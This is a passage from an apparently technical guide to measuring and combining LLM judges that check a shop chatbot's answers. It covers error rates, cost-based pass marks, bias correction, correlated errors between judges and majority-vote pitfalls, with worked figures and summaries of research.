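(30 × 6.67 + 20 × 20) / (150 × 6.67 + 50 × 20) = 600 / 2,000 = 30%

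The true-accept rate needs the same correction. The margin on the 30% is about 8 points, not 6, because the estimate depends heavily on the 50 bad answers in the larger group. Labelling 700 answers at random would have given about the same margin. Oversampling mainly helps by giving the shop more examples of each fault, which makes it easier to see which kinds of fault the judge misses.

### Why raw agreement misleads

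The share of acceptable answers in the test set also affects how good a judge looks. This table shows one judge, with a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 30%, on three test sets. Balanced accuracy is again the average of the judge's accuracy on acceptable answers and its accuracy on unacceptable ones.

| Acceptable answers | Judge's raw agreement | Raw agreement if you pass everything | Judge's kappa | Judge's balanced accuracy |
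|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 80% |
| 95% | 89% | 95% | 0.34 | 80% |

When 95% of answers are acceptable, passing every answer even gives higher raw agreement with the human labels than using the judge. Kappa corrects for this, but it falls from 0.60 to 0.34 even though the judge hasn't changed, so you can't compare kappas from test sets with different shares of bad answers. Balanced accuracy stays the same, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that it is the right metric for LLM judges. It weights the two kinds of error equally, so a shop should still look at both error rates.

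A judge that usually agrees with people can also produce a badly biased pass rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on 90% of answers and all its mistakes go in one direction, its pass rate can be up to 10 points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two chatbots, it could rank them wrongly even when their true pass rates are almost 20 points apart.

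### Setting the pass mark from costs

If the judge returns a score, raising the pass mark lowers both accept rates. The best pass mark depends on what each error costs. Suppose a needless rejection costs the shop $2 in staff time, and 80 of every 100 answers are acceptable. The table shows the cost of errors per 100 answers if a false accept costs $2 and if it costs $20, as an invented refund might.

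| Pass mark | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Cost at $20 per false accept | Cost at $2 per false accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 50% | $205 | $25 |
| Medium | 90% | 30% | $136 | $28 |
| High | 75% | 10% | $80 | $44 |
| Very high | 50% | 5% | $100 | $82 |

The low mark is cheapest if each false accept costs $2, and the high mark is cheapest at $20, although it rejects a quarter of the good answers. The cheapest mark also depends on the share of bad answers. If only 5 in 100 were bad, the medium mark would be cheapest at $20, because the high mark would reject many more good answers for each bad one it caught.

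If the judge's score is a reliable probability that the answer is acceptable, there is a shortcut. Pass the answer only if that probability exceeds

cost of a false accept / (cost of a false accept + cost of a false reject)

which is 20/22, or 91%, in the expensive case. A judge that returns only "pass" or "reject" has no score to adjust, but the shop can run it five times and choose how many passes to require. Either way, it should choose the mark on the development set and measure the accept rates on the test set. Otherwise it will tend to pick a mark that did well by luck.

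### Correcting a reported pass rate

Once the judge is running, the shop will probably want to track the share of answers it passes. That isn't the share that are acceptable. If t is the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate, then

observed pass rate = t × true share + f × (1 − true share)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed pass rate − f) / (t − f)

If a judge passes 78% of all answers, 90% of the correct ones (t = 0.9) and 30% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.3), the true share of correct answers is (0.78 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 80%. Rogan and Gladen introduced this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

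The uncorrected rate is only 2 points off here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rates to show that the judge overstates quality when fewer than 75% of answers are acceptable and understates it when more are. If half the answers were acceptable, the judge would pass 60%. The judge's pass rate also changes by only t − f times the true change, so a rise from 80% to 90% acceptable would appear as a rise from 78% to 84% passing.

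Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise, because t and f come from a limited number of labels. Suppose the shop runs the judge on 10,000 answers and can afford 400 human labels.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 78% | 1 point, ignoring the bias |
| Corrected, using 200 good and 200 bad labelled answers | 80% | 6 points |
| 400 random answers labelled by people, no judge | 80% | 4 points |
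| The same 400 random labels combined with the judge's verdicts | 80% | 3 points |

For a single estimate, the shop would do better to label random answers and ignore the judge than to use the correction. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers would need to be right about 89% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone at this level of quality. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

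The correction is more useful for repeated estimates, because the shop can measure t and f once and apply them to each week's pass rate without new labels. This works even if the share of good answers changes, as long as t and f stay the same.

It fails in several situations:

- **The judge barely separates good from bad.** If t is 0.6 and f is 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of 2 points in the pass rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. If t equals f, the pass rate carries no information about quality at all.
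- **One kind of label is scarce.** *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. One catalogue had only three labelled examples of items that weren't, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.
- **The judge's error rates change with the material.** In the same work, the judge's error rate was 2% on one catalogue and 22% on another. Rates measured on returns questions may be wrong for warranty questions, so it is safer to measure and correct each type separately.
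- **The judge misses most failures.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a live transaction system that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. When such a judge reports almost no failures, the true rate could still be high.

A judge's error rates on one kind of example may not carry over to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points, then corrected the estimates for the judge's errors. Its labelled examples included no pairs of human reviewers, but the study applied the correction to such pairs and describes this as "a plausible but untested assumption".

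### How many human labels a judge can save

The most precise method in the table takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adjusts it by the average gap between human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones. It then takes a weighted average of this adjusted rate and the pass rate from the human labels alone. The adjusted rate gets more weight when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with the labels. If the labelled answers aren't a random sample, the shop has to reweight them.

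Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this if it uses only pass-or-reject verdicts and a random sample of labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the number of labels is worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

times as many, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. For the shop's judge, r is 0.58 and the factor is 1.5, so 400 labels are worth about 600.

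They also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is right no more often than the model it grades. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its judge is right 88% of the time, people still have to label at least half as many answers as they would without the judge, however many answers the judge grades. Because most of the chatbot's answers are right, even a small share of judging errors is large compared with the share of wrong answers the judge has to find.

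The limit is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the chatbot. If it makes half as many, the maximum factor is 4. A judge could make fewer mistakes when checking an answer is much easier than writing it, which may be true when it only has to compare one sentence with one passage. But these are upper limits, and a judge can have high agreement and still save no labels. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of 2024 judged a much weaker one.

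This limit applies to estimating average quality. A judge that saves few labels can still be useful for deciding which individual answers to send.

### Repairing a rubric without human labels

Improving a rubric using only the judges' disagreements would avoid the expense of human labels. Han and Kim tested this approach with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets that people had already graded: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat replies based on background facts (USR).

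Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split each rubric into separate clauses, except for HealthBench, whose criteria were already separate. The judges graded a development set clause by clause, and software ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote up to half of the clauses in each rubric, to a maximum of five, starting with the most disputed. It saw the cases on which the judges disagreed and the judges' reasons, but no human labels.

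The judges then graded the remaining data under six versions of each rubric:

- the original
- a published judging prompt for the same task
- a single rewrite of the whole rubric, made without information about disputes
- the original split into a list of clauses
- that list with the disputed clauses rewritten
- that list with the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, rewritten

The whole experiment took 129,770 requests. The table shows what changed when the rubric's disputed clauses were rewritten, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Agreement with people uses a different measure for each dataset.

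| Dataset | Judges with each other | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other but not detectably more with the experts. Han and Kim had decided before the experiment to count a change in agreement between judges only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The changes on the other two datasets did not meet that standard. The judges' agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after Han and Kim adjusted for making nine comparisons.

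On SummEval, judges agreed with one another 0.074 more when the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than when it rewrote randomly chosen ones, so the gain didn't come from rewriting in general. But the judges' agreement with people was slightly higher with the random rewrites on all three datasets, though each difference could be due to chance.

This is probably because the editor can see that a clause has two readings but not which one the human graders used. Suppose judges disagree about whether "You can only exchange it" says that there is no refund. If the editor settled the dispute by requiring the word "refund", the judges would agree, but they would reject an answer that the shop's rubric accepts. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

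The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The editor rewrote each clause only once, and on HealthBench the rewritten criteria covered just 15% of the test cases. The editor was also from the same model family as three of the judges, so it may have favoured wording that those judges interpret the same way.

Another approach is to drop disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion as

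(1 + cases where all judges agree) / (2 + all cases)

and keep it if the score is at least 0.8. A criterion with full agreement on 9 of 10 cases scores 0.83 and stays, while one with 7 of 10 scores 0.67 and goes. On a set of legal tasks, this raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. They report gains on financial research reports too, but there they compared the judges with labels from language models, so those gains say little about agreement with people.

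The legal result is consistent with Han and Kim's, because removing hard criteria can raise average agreement without improving any judge's verdicts on the remaining ones. The judges' agreement with each other on a criterion correlated only weakly (0.127) with their agreement with people on it. The judges were also still too lenient, marking 56–63% of the criteria as met when people marked 47%.

Dropping criteria makes sense for a benchmark that has hundreds and mainly needs to rank systems. On the financial decision tasks, the filter kept 286 of 624 criteria. A shop with only five questions can't drop the one about refunds just because judges disagree on it, since misleading a customer who expects a refund may cost the most money.

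### When to test again

The measured rates apply only to the judge, rubric and mix of answers tested. If the shop rewords the rubric or the provider updates the judge's model, the shop can rerun the judge on its labelled answers to measure the rates again. If the change alters what counts as acceptable, people have to regrade the affected answers first.

As with reward models, a new answering model requires fresh answers and labels, and so does a new product line or returns policy. Labelling a few random answers every month is also worthwhile, although a small sample will reveal only a large change.

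Between tests, comparing the judge with a second one can reveal errors without any labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) is based on the fact that two judges that give opposite verdicts can't both be right. If they disagree on 30% of answers, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one is wrong on 15% or more. The shop could set a limit on disagreement and have people label a new sample whenever the judges exceed it.

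The alarm can't show which judge is wrong. It also can't show that two judges are right when they agree, because both may be passing the same bad answers. Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the alarm on only 25 comparisons.

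## Measuring how far judges share their errors

A second judge adds less the more often both judges pass the same bad answers. Suppose two judges each pass 10% of the shop's bad answers, and the shop sends an answer only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, both pass 10% of 10% of the bad answers, or 1%.

In practice, judges tend to make mistakes on the same answers. If their errors on bad answers have a correlation of 0.39, the share that both pass is

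0.10 × 0.10 + 0.39 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.045

or about 4.5%. Out of 1,000 bad answers, one judge passes 100, two independent judges pass 10, and these two pass 45. The second judge still stops more than half of what the first one misses, but anyone who simply multiplied the two rates would expect it to stop nine tenths.

A second judge also rejects more good answers. If each judge rejects 10% of good answers, with the same correlation, both pass 84.5% of them, compared with 90% for one judge. For every 100 answers, 80 of them good, adding the second judge stops 1.1 more bad answers and loses 4.4 more good ones. The second judge is worth adding only if accepting a bad answer costs the shop more than about four times as much as rejecting a good one.

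### Computing the correlation from labelled answers

The correlation between two yes-or-no records is called phi. To calculate it, the shop runs both judges on answers that people have already labelled as bad and counts how often each judge passes them. Here are invented counts for 200 bad answers:

| | B passes | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A rejects | 20 | 120 | 140 |
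| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Judge A passes 30%, judge B passes 25%, and both pass 15%. If they were independent, both would pass 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. Phi compares the difference with the spread of each judge's errors:

phi = (0.15 − 0.30 × 0.25) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.38

A phi of 0 means the errors are uncorrelated, and a phi of 1 means the judges err on exactly the same answers. To calculate phi in a spreadsheet, you can enter 1 for each error and 0 for each correct verdict, then use the ordinary correlation function. With 200 bad answers, the margin of error for phi is about 0.14.

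For a larger panel, calculate phi for every pair of judges and take the average. The effective number of judges is then

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

where k is the number of judges. The formula comes from survey research, where ten interviews in one street are less informative than ten spread across a city. Three judges with an average phi of 0.39 count as 3/1.78, or about 1.7 independent judges. As k grows, the result approaches 1/phi, so at this correlation no number of judges can count as more than 2.6.

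The correlation also predicts the accuracy of a majority vote fairly well. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes over repeated calls to the same judge. Errors across these calls had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one dataset. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the majority's accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that used the measured correlation were always within 2.

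The effective number describes how much noise averaging removes, but it doesn't determine how many bad answers a whole panel will pass. With three or more judges, it is better to count the labelled bad answers that every judge passed. The shop should also calculate phi separately for bad and good answers. If two judges each err on 30% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, an equal mix of bad and good answers gives a phi of 0.06 even when the judges' errors are independent within each group.

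### Nine judges that count as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured phi for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main test used 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two short texts and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a sentence in an answer against a policy passage. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the general preference test.

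| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine-judge panel scored only 0.2 points higher than Qwen3-32B alone. On the other three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Most of the nine judges were redundant, since even a panel of five was equivalent to only 1.96 independent judges on average.

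Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than they would be if the judges made errors independently. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. On the other 29 unanimous items, all nine gave the same wrong label, which independent judges of this quality would almost never do.

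The last row of the table comes from a simulation. Kohli divided the items into three groups according to how much the human labellers disagreed. For each judge and group, Kohli calculated how often the judge gave each possible label, for each correct label. The simulation used those frequencies to draw each judge's vote at random, independently of the other judges' votes, and took the majority vote. On MNLI, the simulated panel was right 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

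More varied judges would not necessarily raise accuracy by those 22 points. The simulation treats all the items in a group as equally hard for a given judge. If a few items mislead almost every model, the simulation spreads those mistakes over the whole group, where the other judges outvote them. Dividing the items into ten groups instead of three accounted for only 13.5% of the gap on MNLI, but the groups are still based on what people find hard, and every model can struggle with an item that people find easy.

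More complex ways of combining the judges' votes helped very little. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's error rates without labels scored only 70.7% on MNLI, though it added 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. Giving less weight to judges with correlated errors added 1.4 points on RewardBench but subtracted 2.5 on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat all these methods on every set except MNLI. If all nine judges make the same mistake, no weighting of their votes can recover the right answer.

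### How much of this applies to RAG

Many of Kohli's items are ambiguous. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so some of the judges' "errors" are answers that a large minority of people also chose. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. A team with a prescriptive rubric should have fewer ambiguous items. But even on the 179 clearer items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

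Panels of people also fell short of independence. When Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the 100 human ones, the resulting panels were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. Because the draws for each item were independent, this shortfall comes only from some items being more ambiguous than others. It corresponds to a phi of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the judges. On this rough comparison, ambiguity explains between a fifth and a half of the judges' correlation, depending on the dataset.

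Several of the nine judges were old models, but newer ones do no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three natural language inference datasets. By the same formula, the 32 judges were equivalent to 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges. All 32 were wrong on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items. The judges looked somewhat more varied when the researchers compared their labels with the full spread of human labels instead of a single correct one. The panel's votes matched that spread about as closely as the votes of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

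Changing the prompt doesn't seem to help either. When Kohli reworded it, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' output more random, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first raised phi to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

None of this evidence comes from RAG, which is its biggest gap. The judges read a few sentences, with no retrieved passages and no rubric. Phi could be lower in RAG because a judge can settle many questions by rereading the policy, or higher because every judge receives the same incomplete passages. For planning, 0.39 is a reasonable guess, but the shop should replace it with its own measurement as soon as it has labelled enough bad answers.

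### When a panel beats a single judge

An earlier, well-known result seems to contradict Kohli's. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) agreed with people better than GPT-4 did. The judges compared answers with a reference, and the table shows their kappa with human graders.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
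|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 but did about as well as its own best member, which is close to what Kohli found. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline on this task. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that taking the median of several judges did not reliably beat the best judge on any of seven sets of graded answers.

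A panel of judges is mainly useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. The best judge varied across Verga and colleagues' question sets, and the panel was never much worse than the best one. A team with a few hundred labelled answers can use them to find its best judge and avoid paying for the others.

Panels may help more with ranking chatbots than with checking single answers. On a set of hard chat prompts, Verga and colleagues' panel matched human voters' rankings more closely than any single judge did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for the panel's best member. If each judge favours different chatbots, averaging their scores cancels out some of that favouritism.

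A small, well-chosen panel can also beat a large one. On MNLI, a majority vote of all 32 judges in Li, Yu and Li's study was right 68.6% of the time, while the best single judge was right 72.0% of the time. The five most accurate judges together reached 73.3%. Replacing two of those five with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra raised this to 74.3%. The replacements ranked 13th and 18th in individual accuracy, but they made different mistakes. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the panel and measured its accuracy on the same items.

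Choosing judges from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the average phi was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and the least correlated was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. A team that wants two judges should measure phi for each candidate pair.

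### Why stronger models may overlap more

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

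Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone, but the differences between pairs are still informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

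Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They calculated agreement between two models from the probabilities each gave to every option, then subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

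The two inference studies are consistent with this pattern. The 32 newer judges count as only about two independent ones, which implies an average phi between 0.43 and 0.49. Kohli's older judges had 0.33 to 0.39 on the same datasets. Part of the rise may be because the newer panel includes up to five models from one company. Still, upgrading both of a team's judges may not make them check each other better, because each may make fewer mistakes while a larger share of the remaining ones coincide.

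### When the judge shares the chatbot's mistakes

A judge can also share errors with the chatbot it is checking. Suppose the chatbot misreads the policy on 20% of questions, and the judge would misread it on 10% if it had to answer them. If their errors were independent, the judge would misread 10% of the questions that the chatbot got wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, the figure is

(0.20 × 0.10 + 0.39 × √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.20 = 0.33

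or 33%. If both take the 30-day refund rule to cover opened headphones, the judge will probably pass the false promise of a refund.

Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used a judge model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B judged written answers without a key. It marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). For all nine judges they tested, models more similar to the judge got higher scores than their accuracy explained.

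Most research on this subject concerns self-preference, the tendency of a judge to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models. The difficulty is establishing what "equally good" means, because a strong model's answers may deserve high scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then grade all 5,364 answers, which three people also graded. They modelled each judge's score as

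score = the judge's leniency + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

with an adjustment for the quality being graded, such as completeness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and they favoured their families too. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The human scores were noisy, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.28, so some of the bonus could reflect real quality that the human scores missed.

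Later studies differ on the size and cause of self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that it disappeared when judges weren't told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it. In medicine, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, and that revealing who wrote each answer changed this bias by only about 8%. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model. Without that comparison, a judge that errs only because a question is hard can look biased.

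Self-preference seems to be a smaller problem in RAG. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) didn't find the bias that earlier studies had reported outside RAG. In a separate study, Selvam and Ghosh had each answer graded by the model that wrote it and by other models, and found no robust evidence that judges miss more errors in their own model's answers.

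That second result is reassuring about favouritism but not about shared misreading. The errors came from passages that Selvam and Ghosh had altered, so the answering model hadn't misread anything and the judge had no misreading to repeat. When a chatbot applies the 30-day rule to the wrong goods, a judge from the same family reads the same words and may well make the same mistake.

This is why the shop has to measure a judge's false-accept rate on bad answers that its own chatbot wrote. Planted errors, or errors from another model, can make the judge look much better than it is. If the judge passes 10% of planted errors but 33% of the chatbot's own, and 20 out of 100 answers are bad, customers will get six or seven bad answers instead of the two the shop expected. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but the judge's false-accept rate on the chatbot's own errors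 is a better guide to how many it will miss.

### Finding out why judges agree on a bad answer

Judges can pass the same bad answer because they learned the same things in training, read the rubric in the same unintended way, or received the same faulty evidence. Phi doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, and they need different fixes. The shop can learn more by having staff read the bad answers that every judge passed and note what went wrong in each.

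Shared training matters most when the policy is unusual. Many shops give refunds for opened goods, so several judges may accept a promised refund as plausible and miss the word "unopened". Lee and colleagues' experiments with wrong reference answers showed how readily some judges fall back on what they learned in training. The shop can test for this by replacing the policy with an equally clear one that states the opposite rule. If the verdicts barely change, the judges are relying on their training instead of the policy.

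When judges misread the rubric in the same way, their errors cluster on one criterion. Suppose every judge accepts "You can exchange them within 14 days" as telling the customer that there is no refund, while staff don't. Adding another judge won't help, because it will probably read the question the same way. The shop should add that answer to the rubric as an example of a "no". It should then check the new verdicts against human labels, because Han and Kim's experiment showed that judges can come to agree on the wrong reading.

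Shared evidence is the hardest cause of shared errors for judges to detect. If the retriever returns the outdated help page from earlier, nine careful judges will pass an answer that gives its 14-day exchange period, just as one would. They will also pass an answer that leaves out an exception if the search missed the document containing it.

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives an idea of how strongly evidence can override the differences between models. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer the same questions with different material:

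| Material | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 45% |
| Irrelevant | 20% | 20% |
| Half of the relevant material | 78% | 81% |
| All of it | 93% | 95% |

Without any material, Claude was 13 points more accurate than the other model. With irrelevant material, both did worse than with none, and Claude was no longer more accurate. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge depends on its context in much the same way.

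The number of errors caused by missing evidence depends on the documents. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced the mistakes of a system that retrieves evidence and judges claims against it. When the evidence was easy to find, the system made 62 errors. The judge had all the evidence in 56 of them, so a different judge might have caught some of those. When the system had to search full document collections, it made 90 errors. The evidence wasn't in the collection in 37 of them, and the search missed it in another 28. A second judge with the same passages would have had little chance of correcting those 65.

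The shop's measurement of phi can miss this problem too. If the people who label the answers see only the retrieved passages, they will mark the 14-day answer as acceptable, and the judges' shared mistake won't count as an error. At least some of the labellers should check answers against the current policy and be free to search for it themselves. The shop can also add a few outdated pages to the test, with their dates visible. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) credits a judge with noticing a replaced document only if the judge gives that as the reason, so a vague complaint about the content doesn't count.

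## Combining checks that fail in different places

A team using several verifiers needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can require all of them, a majority, or just one to pass an answer before sending it. It can also run a cascade, in which a verifier that is cheap to run decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a more expensive judge.

Suppose the shop has three judges, each of which passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and the verdicts of any two have a correlation of 0.39, the planning figure from earlier. Pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often all three agree, so this table assumes that they give one shared verdict on 39% of answers and decide independently on the rest. In the cascade, a cheap verifier passes 70% of good answers and 10% of bad ones outright, and rejects 5% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. The rest go to one judge, which passes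 most of the good ones and about a third of the bad. The costs are for errors per 100 answers, 80 of them good, at $2 per false reject.

| Rule | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Judge calls per answer | Cost at $20 per false accept | Cost at $2 per false accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 1 | $136 | $28 |
| All three must pass | 80% | 13% | 2.5 | $86 | $38 |
| Two of three must pass | 94% | 25% | 2.1 | $108 | $19 |
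| Any one is enough | 96% | 52% | 1.4 | $213 | $27 |
| Cascade | 92% | 24% | 0.3, plus the cheap check | $109 | $22 |

Requiring all three checks to pass is cheapest when a false accept costs $20, and voting is cheapest when it costs $2. If the checks' errors were independent, requiring all three to pass would let through only 3% of bad answers instead of 13%. The number of calls is calculated for a system that stops once the outcome is settled, for instance at the first rejection when all three must pass.

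Voting makes sense only among checks that test the same requirement. A false promise of a 30-day refund fails a groundedness check but could easily pass checks for relevance and tone, so it would win a majority vote and reach the customer. When checks test different requirements, an answer should have to pass all of them. Passing any one check is enough when the checks cover alternative sources of support, such as two passages that could each back the same claim.

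### When a majority makes things worse

In the table, voting helps with both kinds of error because most judges reject most bad answers. If a bad answer misleads most judges, voting makes it more likely to pass. Suppose each call passes a good answer 90% of the time and a certain kind of bad answer 70% of the time. With three independent calls, a majority passes 97% of the good answers and 78% of the bad ones. The pass rate rises by a factor of 1.12 for the bad answers and 1.08 for the good ones, so a larger share of the answers that pass are bad.

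Iyengar proves the general condition in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* Taking a majority of k calls lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

false-accept rate with k calls / false-accept rate with one call > true-accept rate with k calls / true-accept rate with one call

An increase in false accepts alone isn't enough to meet the condition, because true accepts may rise faster. The condition applies only to the ceiling. With few attempts, extra calls also change how often no answer passes.

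Iyengar checked the condition with eight LLM judges, sending each call to one of them at random.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, nine calls compared with one | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted, nine calls compared with one | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions where nine calls changed the ceiling | Lower on 61% | Higher on 86% |
| Change in final accuracy, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

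The judges met the condition on the mathematics problems, where at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers, but not on the science questions. The harm on MATH-500 was tiny, so the main drawback there was eight wasted calls.

Those calls can use a large share of the budget. In a test with a fixed budget, where a judge call used as much of it as writing another answer, always making nine calls gave accuracy 1.7 points below the best plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always making one call gave accuracy 0.1 points below the best plan on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA. A team can test whether the condition holds by running the judge several times on each of its labelled answers and comparing the two ratios.

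### Cheap decision models and LLM judges

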